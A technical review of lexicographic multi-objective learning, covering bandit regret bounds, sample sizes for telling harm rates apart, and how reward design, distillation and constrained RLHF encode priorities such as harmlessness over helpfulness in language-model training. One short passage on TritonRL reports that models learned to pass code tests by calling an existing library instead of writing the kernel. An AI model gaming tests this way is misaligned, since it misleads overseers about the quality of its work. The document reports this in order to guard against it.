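The 1.96 keeps the chance of reporting a difference between two equally safe policies at 5 per cent. The 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of this size. For probabilities of 0.010 and 0.011, n is about 163,000 episodes of each policy, which together would cause harm about 3,400 times. The required n grows with the inverse square of the difference, so telling 0.010 from 0.0101 takes about 15.6 million episodes of each policy.

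Comparing A with B is harder still, because they tie. After 163,000 episodes of each, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference in risk is about ±0.0007. A hundred times as many episodes would narrow it to ±0.00007. The interval never shrinks to zero, so lexicographic Q-learning needs a tolerance.

*Lexicographic Multiarmed Bandit* (Hüyük and Tekin, 2019) calls this the *identifiability problem*. A learner can become almost certain that B does better than A on the second objective, but it can never be sure that B is the best policy, because A might be very slightly safer.

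### Regret with several objectives

Researchers have studied this problem mainly in *multi-armed bandits*, which are decision problems with a single state. In each of T rounds, the learner picks one of K options, called arms, and receives a random reward from it. Its *regret* is the total expected reward it loses by not always playing the best arm. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average loss per round tends to zero.

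With ranked objectives, each arm a has an average reward μᵢ(a) for every objective i, and the learner has a separate regret for each:

Rᵢ(T) = sum over all rounds t of [μᵢ(a\*) − μᵢ(aₜ)],

where a\* is the lexicographically best arm and aₜ is the arm played in round t. This is the *general* regret. Hüyük and Tekin mostly use a *priority-based* regret, which counts a loss on objective i only if the arm ties with a\* on every higher objective. For the three policies, where B is best, playing an arm once adds these amounts:

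| Policy | General regret (harm, task) | Priority-based regret (harm, task) |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 4) | (0, 4) |
| B | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| C | (0.001, −95) | (0.001, 0) |

General regret can be negative on a lower objective, as it is for C.

Xue, Lin and colleagues (2025) object in *Multiple Trade-offs* that priority-based regret is meaningless when there are infinitely many arms. Suppose the arms are all the speeds from 0 to 1, and only a speed of exactly 0 is best on the first objective. A learner that plays 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on never ties with the best arm, so its priority-based regret on every lower objective is zero, even if it ignores those objectives.

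### Learning without prior knowledge

Tekin and Turgay had already studied two ranked objectives in *Multi-objective Contextual Multi-armed Bandit with a Dominant Objective* (2017), and proved that regret on both can grow more slowly than T. Hüyük and Tekin allowed any number of objectives and published the final version of their work in 2021. Their algorithm for a learner without prior knowledge, PF-LEX, works as follows:

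1. Compute a confidence interval for each arm's average reward on each objective.
2. Find the arms that might be best on the first objective. If the interval of any of them is still wider than ε, play such an arm to learn more about it.
3. Otherwise, treat arms with overlapping intervals as tied, and use the next objective to choose among them.

If A overlaps with B and B overlaps with C, the algorithm treats all three as tied, even if A and C do not overlap.

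Narrowing the intervals to about ε takes about 1/ε² plays per arm, and treating unequal arms as tied can add up to about ε of regret per round for each arm in the chain. Total regret over T rounds is therefore roughly 1/ε² + εT. Setting ε to T^(−1/3) makes both terms equal to T^(2/3), which is the bound Hüyük and Tekin prove for priority-based regret, apart from logarithms and the number of arms. The number of objectives appears only inside a logarithm. Good single-objective algorithms achieve √T. Over a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000.

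Hüyük and Tekin tested the algorithm for 100,000 rounds on three arms with average rewards of (0.5, 0.5), (0.5, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.9). The first arm is lexicographically best. Their theorem recommends an ε of about 0.02, which would have required about 200,000 plays per arm, so they used larger values. With ε at 0.32, the regret on the first objective was 9,820 out of a possible 10,000, because the algorithm treated all three arms as tied and played the third about 98 per cent of the time. With ε at 0.1, this regret fell to 764.

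A learner does much better if it already knows that the best arm averages 0.5 on both objectives, because it can look for an arm that matches these numbers instead of comparing arms with each other. In the same test, its regret on the first objective was 12. Hüyük and Tekin prove that its expected regret stays below a fixed limit however long it plays. The same holds if it knows, for each objective, a level between the best arm's average and that of the arms it has to rule out. The learner can use this level as a threshold, so it never has to confirm a tie.

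### The trade-off parameter

Later work replaces this knowledge with one number, λ, which limits how much a lower objective can gain for each unit lost on a higher one. With two objectives, every arm a must satisfy

μ₂(a) − μ₂(a\*) ≤ λ × [μ₁(a\*) − μ₁(a)].

With more objectives, the bracket becomes the largest loss on any higher objective. For the three policies, λ must be at least 95,000, the weight at which B and C have equal scores.

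Because of the limit, the learner can choose between A and B without confirming that they tie. If the learner knows that B's task value is higher by 4, then for A to be the best policy, B would have to be riskier by at least 4/95,000, or about 0.000042. Once the learner can rule out a difference in risk that large, B must be the better policy. At 95 per cent confidence, this takes about 43 million episodes of each policy.

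Until the learner can tell B from C on harm, an ordinary second filter would discard B, as in lexicographic Q-learning with too large a tolerance. Suppose every estimate is accurate to within W. Arms that pass the first filter, with estimates within 2W of the highest, may truly be worse than the best arm by up to 4W. They may then be better on the second objective by up to 4λW, so the second filter must accept a shortfall of (2 + 4λ)W. The third must accept (2 + 4λ + 4λ²)W, and so on. For this reason the regret bound for objective i contains the factor

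Λᵢ = 1 + λ + λ² + … + λⁱ⁻¹.

This factor, Λᵢ, is always 1 for the first objective. If λ is 10, it is 11 for the second, 111 for the third and 11,111 for the fifth. Reaching the same bound on average regret takes Λᵢ² times as many rounds, or about 12,000 times as many for the third objective.

*Multiple Trade-offs* gives the example of a judgement that a tonne of sulphur dioxide is at most ten times as harmful as a tonne of carbon oxide, which would make λ equal to 10. But the inequality concerns which combinations of rewards the available arms offer, and a designer may not know this even if they know how much the two pollutants matter.

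### Bandit results since 2024

The table leaves out constants and logarithms. All the rows except the first use general regret and a known λ.

| Setting | Bound on the regret for objective i |
|---|---|
| K arms, no λ, priority-based regret | (KT)^(2/3) |
| A continuum of arms | Λᵢ × T^((z+1)/(z+2)) |
| Arms with d features, linear rewards | Λᵢ × d × √T |
| K arms | Λᵢ × √(KT) |
| Linear MDP, N episodes of H steps | Λᵢ × d × H² × √N |
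| Arms that are matrices, m objectives | Λᵢ × √m × (d₁ + d₂) × r × √T |

In *Multiobjective Lipschitz Bandits under Lexicographic Ordering* (2024), Xue, Cheng and colleagues studied a continuum of arms, like the settings of a dial, in which similar arms have similar rewards. The *zooming dimension* z measures how many arms are nearly as good as the best. The bound is √T when z is 0 and T^(2/3) when z is 1, and it approaches T as z grows. Their follow-up paper, *Lexicographic Lipschitz Bandits* (2025), proves that no algorithm can improve this bound's dependence on λ and T.

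*Multiple Trade-offs* gives each arm d known features, such as the topic and length of a news article. An arm's average reward for each objective is a weighted sum of these features, with unknown weights. The algorithm filters the arms in stages, with W equal to 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8 and so on, and plays any arm whose estimate is not yet accurate enough for the current stage. In a test with ten arms and three objectives, the algorithm's regret levelled off within 50,000 rounds, which means it had found the best arm. A single-objective algorithm had the lowest regret on the first objective, but its regret on the third kept rising because it never broke the ties. To speed up learning, the researchers made the confidence intervals ten times narrower than the theory requires, so the guarantee does not cover the version they tested.

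Xue, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Lower Bound*, also ask how many samples it takes to identify the best of K arms. The number grows as 1/gap², as in the calculation for B and C. They give two algorithms:

- *LexElim-Out* deals with one objective at a time and has to know in advance how many arms tie at each level. For the three policies, the designer would have to say that two tie on harm. If the designer said one, the algorithm would probably go on sampling A and B for ever.
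- *LexElim-In* has to know λ instead, and uses every objective in every round. If λ is 0, no arm beats the best one on any objective. An arm that is worse by 0.01 on the first objective and 0.5 on the second then takes about 1/0.5² = 4 samples to rule out instead of 1/0.01² = 10,000, ignoring constants.

In tests with 10, 20 and 30 arms, LexElim-In needed the fewest samples. Its bounds can be lower than the known minimum for a single objective because that minimum applies to learners that receive only one reward per round and are not given λ.

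### From bandits to MDPs

*Multi-objective Linear Reinforcement Learning with Lexicographic Rewards* (Xue, Bu and colleagues, 2025) extends the staged filter to agents whose actions affect later states. In a *linear MDP*, the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d known features of the state and action. The limit λ has to hold at every state and step, and Xue and colleagues leave open whether this requirement can be removed.

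An agent that can earn at most 1 per step cannot have a regret above H × N over N episodes of H steps. The bound is lower than this only if √N is greater than Λᵢ × d × H. With d = 10 features and episodes of 100 steps, that takes a million episodes for the first objective, even ignoring constants and logarithms. Any finite MDP is linear if each state-action pair has its own feature, but 1,000 states and 10 actions then give 10,000 features, and the bound isn't useful before a trillion episodes.

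If the environment is only approximately linear, with errors of up to ε in the rewards and transition probabilities, the regret bound gains an extra term of Λᵢ × ε × d × H² × N. This term grows with every episode, so more data never removes it. With 10 features and 100 steps, an ε of 0.0001 allows a loss of about 10 points per episode out of a possible 100. An ε of 0.001 allows a loss of about all 100, so the bound guarantees nothing.

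### Low-rank bandits and weighted sums

Xue, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Online Lexicographic Generalized Low-Rank Matrix Bandits*, study arms that are matrices, which can describe pairs such as a flight and a hotel. The unknown weights for each objective form a d₁ × d₂ matrix of low rank r, so a few patterns account for all its entries. The bound therefore depends on (d₁ + d₂) × r instead of d₁ × d₂. For 10 × 10 matrices of rank 1, that is 20 instead of 100. The bound also includes a factor of √m, where m is the number of objectives, even for the first objective.

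The paper also proves that, under its limit λ on trade-offs, the lexicographically best arm maximises a weighted sum of the m objectives, with weights (1 + λ)ᵐ⁻¹, …, 1 + λ, 1. For two objectives, this is the large finite weight again. The agent that chooses a speed x, with harm x² and task value x, has no finite λ, because the gain per unit of harm is 1/x, which grows without bound as x approaches 0. The bounds that depend on λ therefore apply only where maximising some scalar reward would also lead to the best arm.

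Xue and colleagues compared both approaches over 10,000 rounds with ten arms and three objectives. The weighted sum had the lowest regret on the second and third objectives, although its theoretical bound is worse. The lexicographic algorithm was about 55 times faster, taking 4 seconds instead of 228, but this was because it updated its estimates from the latest observation rather than recalculating them from all the data. With matrices of rank 2, the lexicographic algorithm's regret on the third objective was still rising at the end. These tests used confidence intervals scaled down to 0.004 of their theoretical width.

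### What the bounds guarantee in practice

*Multiple Trade-offs* states its bound with all the constants, so we can apply it to policies A, B and C. Dividing task value by 100 puts both rewards on a scale of length 1 and reduces λ to 950. Regret over T rounds then cannot exceed T. At 95 per cent confidence, the bound for harm falls below this trivial limit only after about 40 million rounds, and the bound for task value only after about 200 trillion. These are worst-case figures. In the tests, algorithms learned much faster on easy problems, but those runs used narrower intervals than the proofs allow, so a designer who needs a guarantee cannot rely on them.

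The bounds also assume a simple reward structure, in which the learner has to estimate only K averages, d weights or a low-rank matrix. Large neural networks lack this structure because training changes their features, so their outputs are not linear in any fixed set of features. Even if we treated a network as approximately linear, ε would be unknown and the permanent loss would remain. The sample-size calculation doesn't assume any reward structure, because it only counts harmful episodes. Telling apart two fully trained networks with harm probabilities of 0.010 and 0.011 would still take about 163,000 independent episodes of each.

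## Priority orders in the training of language models

Developers of language models also rank their objectives. They may prioritize correctness over brevity, or harmlessness over helpfulness. Here the policy is the model, which assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. In training, the model usually writes a whole response and then receives a single reward for it.

Many projects use *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). The model writes a group of responses to each prompt, often eight, and each response receives a reward R. Training then makes every response more or less likely in proportion to its *advantage*:

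advantage = (R − group average of R) / (group standard deviation of R).

The formula needs one number per response, so a developer who uses GRPO has to build any priority order into that number.

### Weighted sums

Hu and Wu (2025), in *RL-Struct*, trained a four-billion-parameter model to write recipes in JSON, a data format that programs can read only if every bracket and comma is in the right place. The reward is a weighted sum. Valid JSON adds 1.0, as does including all the required fields. Content adds up to 0.5, depending on its overlap with a reference recipe. Formatting adds up to 0.4, and a wrong length subtracts 0.01. They describe the weights of 1.0 for validity and 0.5 for content as an approximation to a lexicographic preference.

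The approximation works well for single responses. Invalid JSON lowers the reward by 1.0, while perfect content, formatting and length together can add at most 0.91, so if two responses include the same fields, the valid one always scores higher. For averages, however, raising the share of valid responses by one percentage point adds only as much reward as raising the average content score by 0.02. A model with 95 per cent valid responses and an average content score of 0.60 gets 0.95 + 0.30 = 1.25 from these two parts. A model with 90 per cent valid responses and an average content score of 0.75 gets 0.90 + 0.375 = 1.275, so training favours the second model even though it breaks the format twice as often.

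After training, 92.1 per cent of the responses were valid, compared with 72.1 per cent after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers. Without the validity reward, the figure was 68.3 per cent. *Constrained decoding*, which blocks every token (a word or part of a word) that would break the format, gave 100 per cent with the same base model. Strict priority for validity would select constrained decoding even though it was about six times slower and its content was slightly less accurate.

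Validity improved mostly in the first 100 training steps and content mostly afterwards. Hu and Wu suggest that the weights caused this sequence, but they also call validity the easier reward to learn, which could explain it equally well. They say that moderate changes to the weight on validity make little difference, but the experiment they cite removes whole rewards rather than varying their weights.

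### Gated rewards

A gated reward pays for a lower objective only if the response meets a higher one. Batra, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *SpatialThinker*, used one to train models that answer questions about images. The model lists the relevant objects with their positions and relations, then reasons about them and gives an answer. The reward is

R = F × (0.1 + 0.2N + 0.5A + 0.2 × A × S).

F is 1 if the response has the right format and A is 1 if the answer is correct; otherwise each is 0. N measures whether the model lists the right number of objects and relations, and S measures how accurately it locates the objects. A correctly formatted response earns at most 0.3 if its answer is wrong, but 0.6 from format and correctness alone if its answer is right. S counts only when A is 1, so locating the objects accurately cannot make up for a wrong answer.

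Without this gate, the models improved their positions at the expense of their answers. Without N, they listed far too many objects, some of which would match by chance. The full reward raised average accuracy on fourteen benchmarks by 7.7 percentage points, compared with 4.4 for conventional training with sparse rewards. The gate seems useful in practice, although the two rewards differ in several parts, not just the gate.

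A gated reward can rank every pair of responses correctly and still rank models incorrectly, because training maximises the average reward. Suppose the reward is 1 plus a conciseness score between 0 and 1 for a correct answer, and 0 for a wrong answer. Every correct answer then outranks every wrong one. But a model that is right 60 per cent of the time, with a conciseness score of 0, averages 0.60. A model that is right 40 per cent of the time, with a conciseness score of 0.8, averages 0.4 × 1.8 = 0.72, so training favours it even though it is less accurate.

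This conflict arises when shorter reasoning leads to more mistakes. The model can only choose between lotteries, such as a long attempt with a 60 per cent chance of success and a short one with a 40 per cent chance. The gate applies after the answer has turned out right or wrong, so, like the arctangent utility, it gives strict priority between outcomes but not between lotteries.

A larger fixed payment for correct answers limits the damage. Suppose wrong answers earn 0 and correct ones earn between m and M. If a\* is the highest accuracy that any policy can reach, the policy that reaches it averages at least a\* × m. A policy with accuracy a averages at most a × M. So the policy with the highest average reward must have an accuracy of at least

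(m/M) × a\*.

In the conciseness example, m is 1 and M is 2, so the policy with the highest average reward could be half as accurate as the most accurate one. If the reward for a correct answer were 10 plus the conciseness score, it would be at least 10/11 as accurate. No finite fixed reward can raise this guarantee to 100 per cent. Even with a fixed reward of 10, a policy with 59 per cent accuracy and a conciseness score of 0.8 averages 6.37, while one with 60 per cent accuracy and a score of 0 averages 6.00.

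*SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) rewards the quality of a solution only if the answer is correct, and adds no fixed reward for correctness. It trains a model on mathematics in two stages. The first stage breaks hard problems into smaller questions and gives credit for each one only if all the earlier answers are right. The second stage returns to the original problems. A wrong answer gets 0, and a correct one gets a quality score, which is the product of three factors: the share of useful steps, a penalty for redundant or mistaken steps, and a factor that falls slowly as the solution gets longer.

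Here m is 0, so the bound guarantees nothing. A correct answer with no useful steps gets the same reward as a wrong one. An accuracy of 60 per cent with an average quality of 0.5 gives an average reward of 0.30, while an accuracy of 50 per cent with an average quality of 0.7 gives 0.35. Adding a fixed reward of 1 for each correct answer would reverse the order, with 0.90 for the first and 0.85 for the second.

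Overall, accuracy did not fall in the experiments. On one of the two training sets, average accuracy across four benchmarks was 53.6 per cent with a reward for correct answers only, 62.4 after the first stage and 64.8 after the gated stage. Accuracy on one benchmark, MATH500, fell from 87.2 to 85.0 per cent during the gated stage, but Liu and colleagues took only one answer per problem there, so the fall could be due to chance.

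Woo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *TritonRL*, trained a model to write fast code for graphics processors. One of their rewards is the code's speed relative to a reference program, capped at 2, if the code is valid and correct, and zero otherwise. On average, speed can still make up for incorrect code under this reward. Code that is always correct and runs at the reference speed averages 1, the same as code that is correct half the time and runs twice as fast. The reward also depends on how reliable the tests of the code are. Other models had learned to pass such tests by calling an existing library instead of writing the code themselves, so Woo and colleagues added a rule-based check and a second language model to catch this.

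GRPO can weaken the effect of a large fixed reward for correctness. Suppose all eight responses to an easy prompt are correct, four with a conciseness score of 0.50 and four with 0.52. Subtracting the group average cancels the fixed reward, and dividing by the standard deviation turns the remaining difference into advantages of −1 and +1. If four responses to a hard prompt are right, four are wrong and all are equally concise, the advantages are also +1 and −1. A difference of 0.02 in conciseness on the easy prompt therefore counts as much as the difference between right and wrong on the hard one. Because the same network answers both, brevity learned on easy prompts can carry over to hard ones.

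### A priority rule that reverses the order

*EvoIdeator* (2026) describes a model that writes research proposals. A second language model checks each proposal against nine criteria. Five are primary: grounding in earlier work, feasibility, a specific problem, treatment of risks, and a method that can test the claim. The other four, which cover layout, writing, innovation and length, are secondary. If a proposal meets at least four primary criteria, its reward is the number of primary criteria that it meets. Otherwise, its reward is the number of all criteria that it meets. This has odd results:

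| Primary criteria met (of 5) | Secondary criteria met (of 4) | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |

A proposal that meets three primary criteria and all four secondary ones earns a reward of 7, which is more than a perfect proposal earns. If it then meets a fourth primary criterion, its reward drops to 4, because the rule removes the secondary points without adding anything in their place. The paper's justification is that secondary criteria should provide extra guidance early in training but should not dilute the signal once a proposal meets nearly all the primary ones. Counting each primary criterion as five points and each secondary one as one point would give the intended priority, since all four secondary criteria together would be worth less than a single primary one.

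The reversal may have had little effect on first drafts. In the tests, 6 per cent of the trained model's first drafts stated the problem well enough and 3 per cent dealt adequately with risks. A draft that meets four primary criteria must meet at least one of these two, so at most 9 per cent of drafts could have met four. The formula scores the rest by counting how many of the nine criteria they meet, without giving any criterion priority.

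After one round of revision, the trained model did better than the untrained one on all five primary criteria, but it met the length limits in only 18 per cent of cases, compared with 33 per cent for the untrained model. The paper attributes such results to the priority for primary criteria. This priority can be only part of the explanation, because the plain count gives length the same weight as feasibility.

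### Choosing a teacher by the first unmet objective

A gated reward still adds the objectives together once a response passes the gate. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, Jang, Campos and Qi (2026) instead use the priority order to choose a teacher. They first train separate specialist models for different objectives, then combine them in one student model by *on-policy distillation*. The student generates a response, and a teacher computes its own probability for each possible next token at every point in that response. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

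For each response, the method (LMOPD for short) checks the objectives in order and stops at the first one the response fails. A response fails correctness if its answer is wrong, and fails a graded objective such as conciseness if it scores below its group's average. The specialist for the failed objective becomes the teacher. If the response passes every objective, the student keeps its current probabilities.

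Suppose the order is correctness, then reasoning quality, then conciseness. A wrong answer goes to the teacher for correctness, however short it is. A long correct answer goes to the teacher for conciseness only if its reasoning is at least as good as the group average.

The conciseness teacher might still make the student less accurate, for example by making it less likely to check its work. A further step therefore compares this teacher's corrections with those of higher-priority teachers and removes any part that conflicts with theirs. This resembles gradient projection, but it works on token probabilities.

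Suppose three next tokens are equally likely: one ends the answer, one begins a check and one begins a repetition. The conciseness teacher would change their log-probabilities by (2, −1, −1), and the correctness teacher by (−1, 1, 0). The dot product is −3, so the two corrections conflict. The projection gives

(2, −1, −1) + 1.5 × (−1, 1, 0) = (0.5, 0.5, −1).

The student still learns to repeat itself less, but it no longer learns to skip the check.

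Jang and colleagues tested this on an unreleased Cohere model with about 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for any one token. The training problems came from a private collection of mathematics problems. The student trained for 40 steps with two teachers or 80 steps with four, on 512 responses per step. A separate language model judged the reasoning. The tests used three sets of competition problems, with 50 answers per problem.

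The main measure is *retained gain*, the student's improvement over the original model as a percentage of the best specialist's improvement. With two teachers, one covered both correctness and reasoning quality, and the other covered conciseness:

| Method | Accuracy | Retained gain: accuracy | Retained gain: reasoning quality | Retained gain: conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMOPD | 0.745 | 103% | 103% | 47% |
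| Averaging the specialists' parameters, 2:1 | 0.735 | 73% | 84% | 44% |
| Gated reward | 0.734 | 70% | 40% | 49% |
| Weighted sum, 25:1:1 | 0.700 | −32% | −2% | 91% |
| Weighted sum, 1:1:1 | 0.559 | −458% | −154% | 356% |

The original model had an accuracy of 0.711. Equal weights on correctness and length reduced this to 0.559, while the average response shrank from 16,300 tokens to 6,200. The weighted sums use GDPO, which rescales each reward within its group before adding the rewards, so small differences in length can count as much as differences in correctness. A weight of 25 on correctness prevented most of the drop in accuracy but left the model slightly less accurate than before training.

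The gated reward gives a wrong answer 0 and a correct answer the average of three numbers, which are 1 and its scores for reasoning quality and conciseness. Given the limit on response length, a correct answer earns between 0.56 and 1. Under the bound for gated rewards, accuracy could therefore fall to 56 per cent of the best achievable level. Accuracy rose in the experiment, so the reversal in the worked case can happen under gating but is not inevitable.

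LMOPD did best on the two higher objectives, but the percentages make its lead look larger than it is. The best specialist was only 3.3 percentage points more accurate than the original model, so the difference between 103 and 70 per cent is about one percentage point of accuracy. LMOPD also needed more training in total, because Jang and colleagues trained candidate specialists for seven rewards, each for 300 steps, whereas the gated and weighted models each took one 300-step run.

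The conciseness teacher must also have handled only about 0.6 per cent of responses, because the routing rule sends it only responses that have a higher-priority teacher to compare against, and only that share had one. The specialist for correctness and reasoning achieves 39 per cent of the conciseness gain by itself, compared with 47 per cent for LMOPD. The two-teacher experiment is therefore mostly a test of copying one specialist.

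The four-teacher experiment tests the priority order more thoroughly. One specialist covered correctness and the soundness of the reasoning. The others covered checking, efficiency and conciseness, in that order. The table gives retained gains, including two simplified versions of LMOPD:

| Method | Accuracy | Sound reasoning | Checking | Efficiency | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMOPD | 91% | 89% | −7% | −2% | 28% |
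| LMOPD without projection | 54% | 70% | −18% | 4% | 40% |
| LMOPD with random teachers | −54% | −2% | −40% | 54% | 76% |
| Gated reward | 57% | 56% | 3% | 31% | 25% |
| Averaging parameters, 2:1:1:1 | 31% | 64% | 4% | 19% | 29% |
| Weighted sum, 25:1:1 | −26% | 6% | −36% | 36% | 46% |

Choosing teachers by priority did much better on the top objectives than choosing them at random. But random choice gives the lower-priority teachers far more responses, so the comparison does not show how much it matters which response goes to which teacher. A control that kept each teacher's share of responses the same would separate the two effects. Projection increased the share of the accuracy gain that was retained from 54 to 91 per cent, about 1.5 percentage points of accuracy. The standard errors of those shares are 13 and 15 points, so the evidence for this improvement is weak.

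Checking and efficiency ended up slightly worse than in the original model. Jang and colleagues warn that strict routing can leave the later teachers with too few responses. If each response had an independent one-half chance of passing each of five tests, the last teacher would receive one response in 32. The researchers suggest guaranteeing each teacher a minimum share of responses or relaxing the tests, either of which would loosen the priority order.

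How LMOPD ranks against its own teachers can depend on whether small differences in accuracy count as ties. LMOPD has an accuracy of 0.748 and the specialist in checking has 0.743, a difference smaller than its standard error. Strict priority therefore ranks LMOPD higher, even though the specialist is better on the next two objectives, with 0.826 against 0.805 for sound reasoning and 0.790 against 0.641 for checking. If we treated the accuracies as tied, the specialist would rank higher. The specialist in sound reasoning has an accuracy of 0.752, so strict priority ranks it above both.

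Jang and colleagues describe their method as a local heuristic with no guarantee of global lexicographic optimality. Projection does not account for how likely each token is, and its single pass through the higher-priority teachers can leave some conflicts unresolved. The researchers repeated only the two-teacher LMOPD run with different random seeds. The three runs retained 89, 103 and 120 per cent of the accuracy gain, so random variation in training alone can change this figure by tens of percentage points. They have not tested the method on other subjects or on models that outside researchers can use.

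### Preference pairs for harmlessness and helpfulness

Huang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *SPA*, put the priority order into the training data. Their method puts harmlessness, or in some tests honesty, before helpfulness, and needs no human labels:

1. The model writes several responses to a prompt and gives each a score from 1 to 10 for harmlessness and another for helpfulness.
2. Using these responses and scores, it writes an improved response and scores that too.
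3. A filter drops the prompt unless the improved response beats all the others on both scores. Another filter drops prompts whose scores vary too much or too little.
4. The remaining responses form pairs. The preferred response is the one with the higher score for harmlessness or, if these scores are equal, for helpfulness.
5. Training makes the preferred response in each pair more likely.

Only step 4 is lexicographic. The scores are whole numbers, so exact ties are possible, and 10 × harmlessness + helpfulness would give the same order. Huang and colleagues prove in an appendix that a large enough finite weight reproduces the order. Their proof then uses a squared-error loss, but they train the model with a different loss.

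Other steps weaken the priority. After the filter in step 3, the improved response scores higher than the others on both measures, so it would rank first under any weighted sum with positive weights. The priority order matters only in pairs of the original responses. Training also weights each pair by a value that depends on the difference between the two responses' total scores. A response with 9 for harmlessness and 5 for helpfulness ranks above one with 7 for each, but both total 14, so the pair gets a weight of zero and the model learns nothing from it.

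Huang and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on up to 300 prompts from each of two safety datasets, SafeRLHF and WildGuard. GPT-4o then scored its responses to 500 test prompts from each:

| Version | SafeRLHF: harmlessness | SafeRLHF: helpfulness | WildGuard: harmlessness | WildGuard: helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.62 | 5.23 | 8.22 | 6.09 |
| Fine-tuned on preferred responses | 9.68 | 5.57 | 9.79 | 3.20 |
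| Unweighted pairs (DPO) | 9.96 | 5.80 | 8.35 | 5.93 |
| SPA | 9.90 | 7.14 | 8.85 | 6.22 |

SPA improved all four scores, but someone who gave harmlessness strict priority would not choose it on either dataset. They would choose the DPO version (DPO is a standard way to train on preference pairs) on SafeRLHF, for an extra 0.06 points of harmlessness, and the fine-tuned version on WildGuard, although that version is far less helpful. Huang and colleagues compare SPA with other methods using weighted averages in which harmlessness counts 5, 10 or 20 times as much as helpfulness. On SafeRLHF, the DPO version would overtake SPA if harmlessness counted about 22 times as much. SPA's results would appeal to someone who gives safety a high but finite weight.

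### Limits on average harm

Other methods set a limit on harm instead of making its avoidance the first priority. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers train a reward model on people's choices between two responses, then train the language model to earn a high reward. Safe RLHF, which Dai and others introduced in 2023, uses separate models for helpfulness and harm. It maximises average helpfulness while keeping the average harm score at or below zero.

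Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a statistical test to this approach. Their method, HC-RLHF, trains a candidate model with a safety margin that allows for uncertainty in the estimated cost. It then tests the candidate on prompts held back from training. The candidate passes if

average cost + t × (standard deviation of cost) / √n

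is no higher than the limit, where n is the number of test responses and t depends on the required confidence. If the candidate fails, the method returns no model.

For example, suppose the limit is zero, the average cost is −0.1 and the standard deviation is 3. At 90 per cent confidence, t is about 1.28. The expression equals about 0.02 with 1,000 test responses, so the candidate fails, but about −0.04 with 4,000, so it passes. Under the test's assumptions, the method has at most a 10 per cent chance of returning a model above the limit.

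In 30 trials with a small model, HC-RLHF never returned an unsafe model. If the true failure rate were 10 per cent, this would happen only about 4 per cent of the time. GPT-4 also compared responses from HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF on 100 prompts. It rated the HC-RLHF response more helpful on 55 and less helpful on 30, and more harmless on 46 and less harmless on 29.

As with other thresholds, helpfulness determines the choice once the average cost is low enough. But the average can be low enough even when a few responses are disastrous. If one response in a hundred has a cost of 50 and the rest have a cost of −1, the average is −0.49, which is below the limit of zero.

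Whether a language model meets the limit also depends on where the cost model places zero. Chittepu and colleagues train the cost model with the standard Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that people consider one response more harmful than another depends only on the difference between their costs. Adding 5 to every cost would leave these probabilities unchanged but could push a safe language model above the limit. Safe RLHF includes extra training terms that raise the costs of harmful responses and lower those of harmless ones, to make zero the boundary between them. HC-RLHF leaves these terms out. The Bradley–Terry formula cannot express strict priority either, because with finite scores every option has some chance of being preferred.

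The statistical guarantee therefore applies to the average output of a learned cost model, which may differ from the harm people would suffer. It also assumes that users will send the same mix of prompts as in the test. Chittepu and colleagues warn that users may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection, and that prompts that were rare in training may become common afterward.
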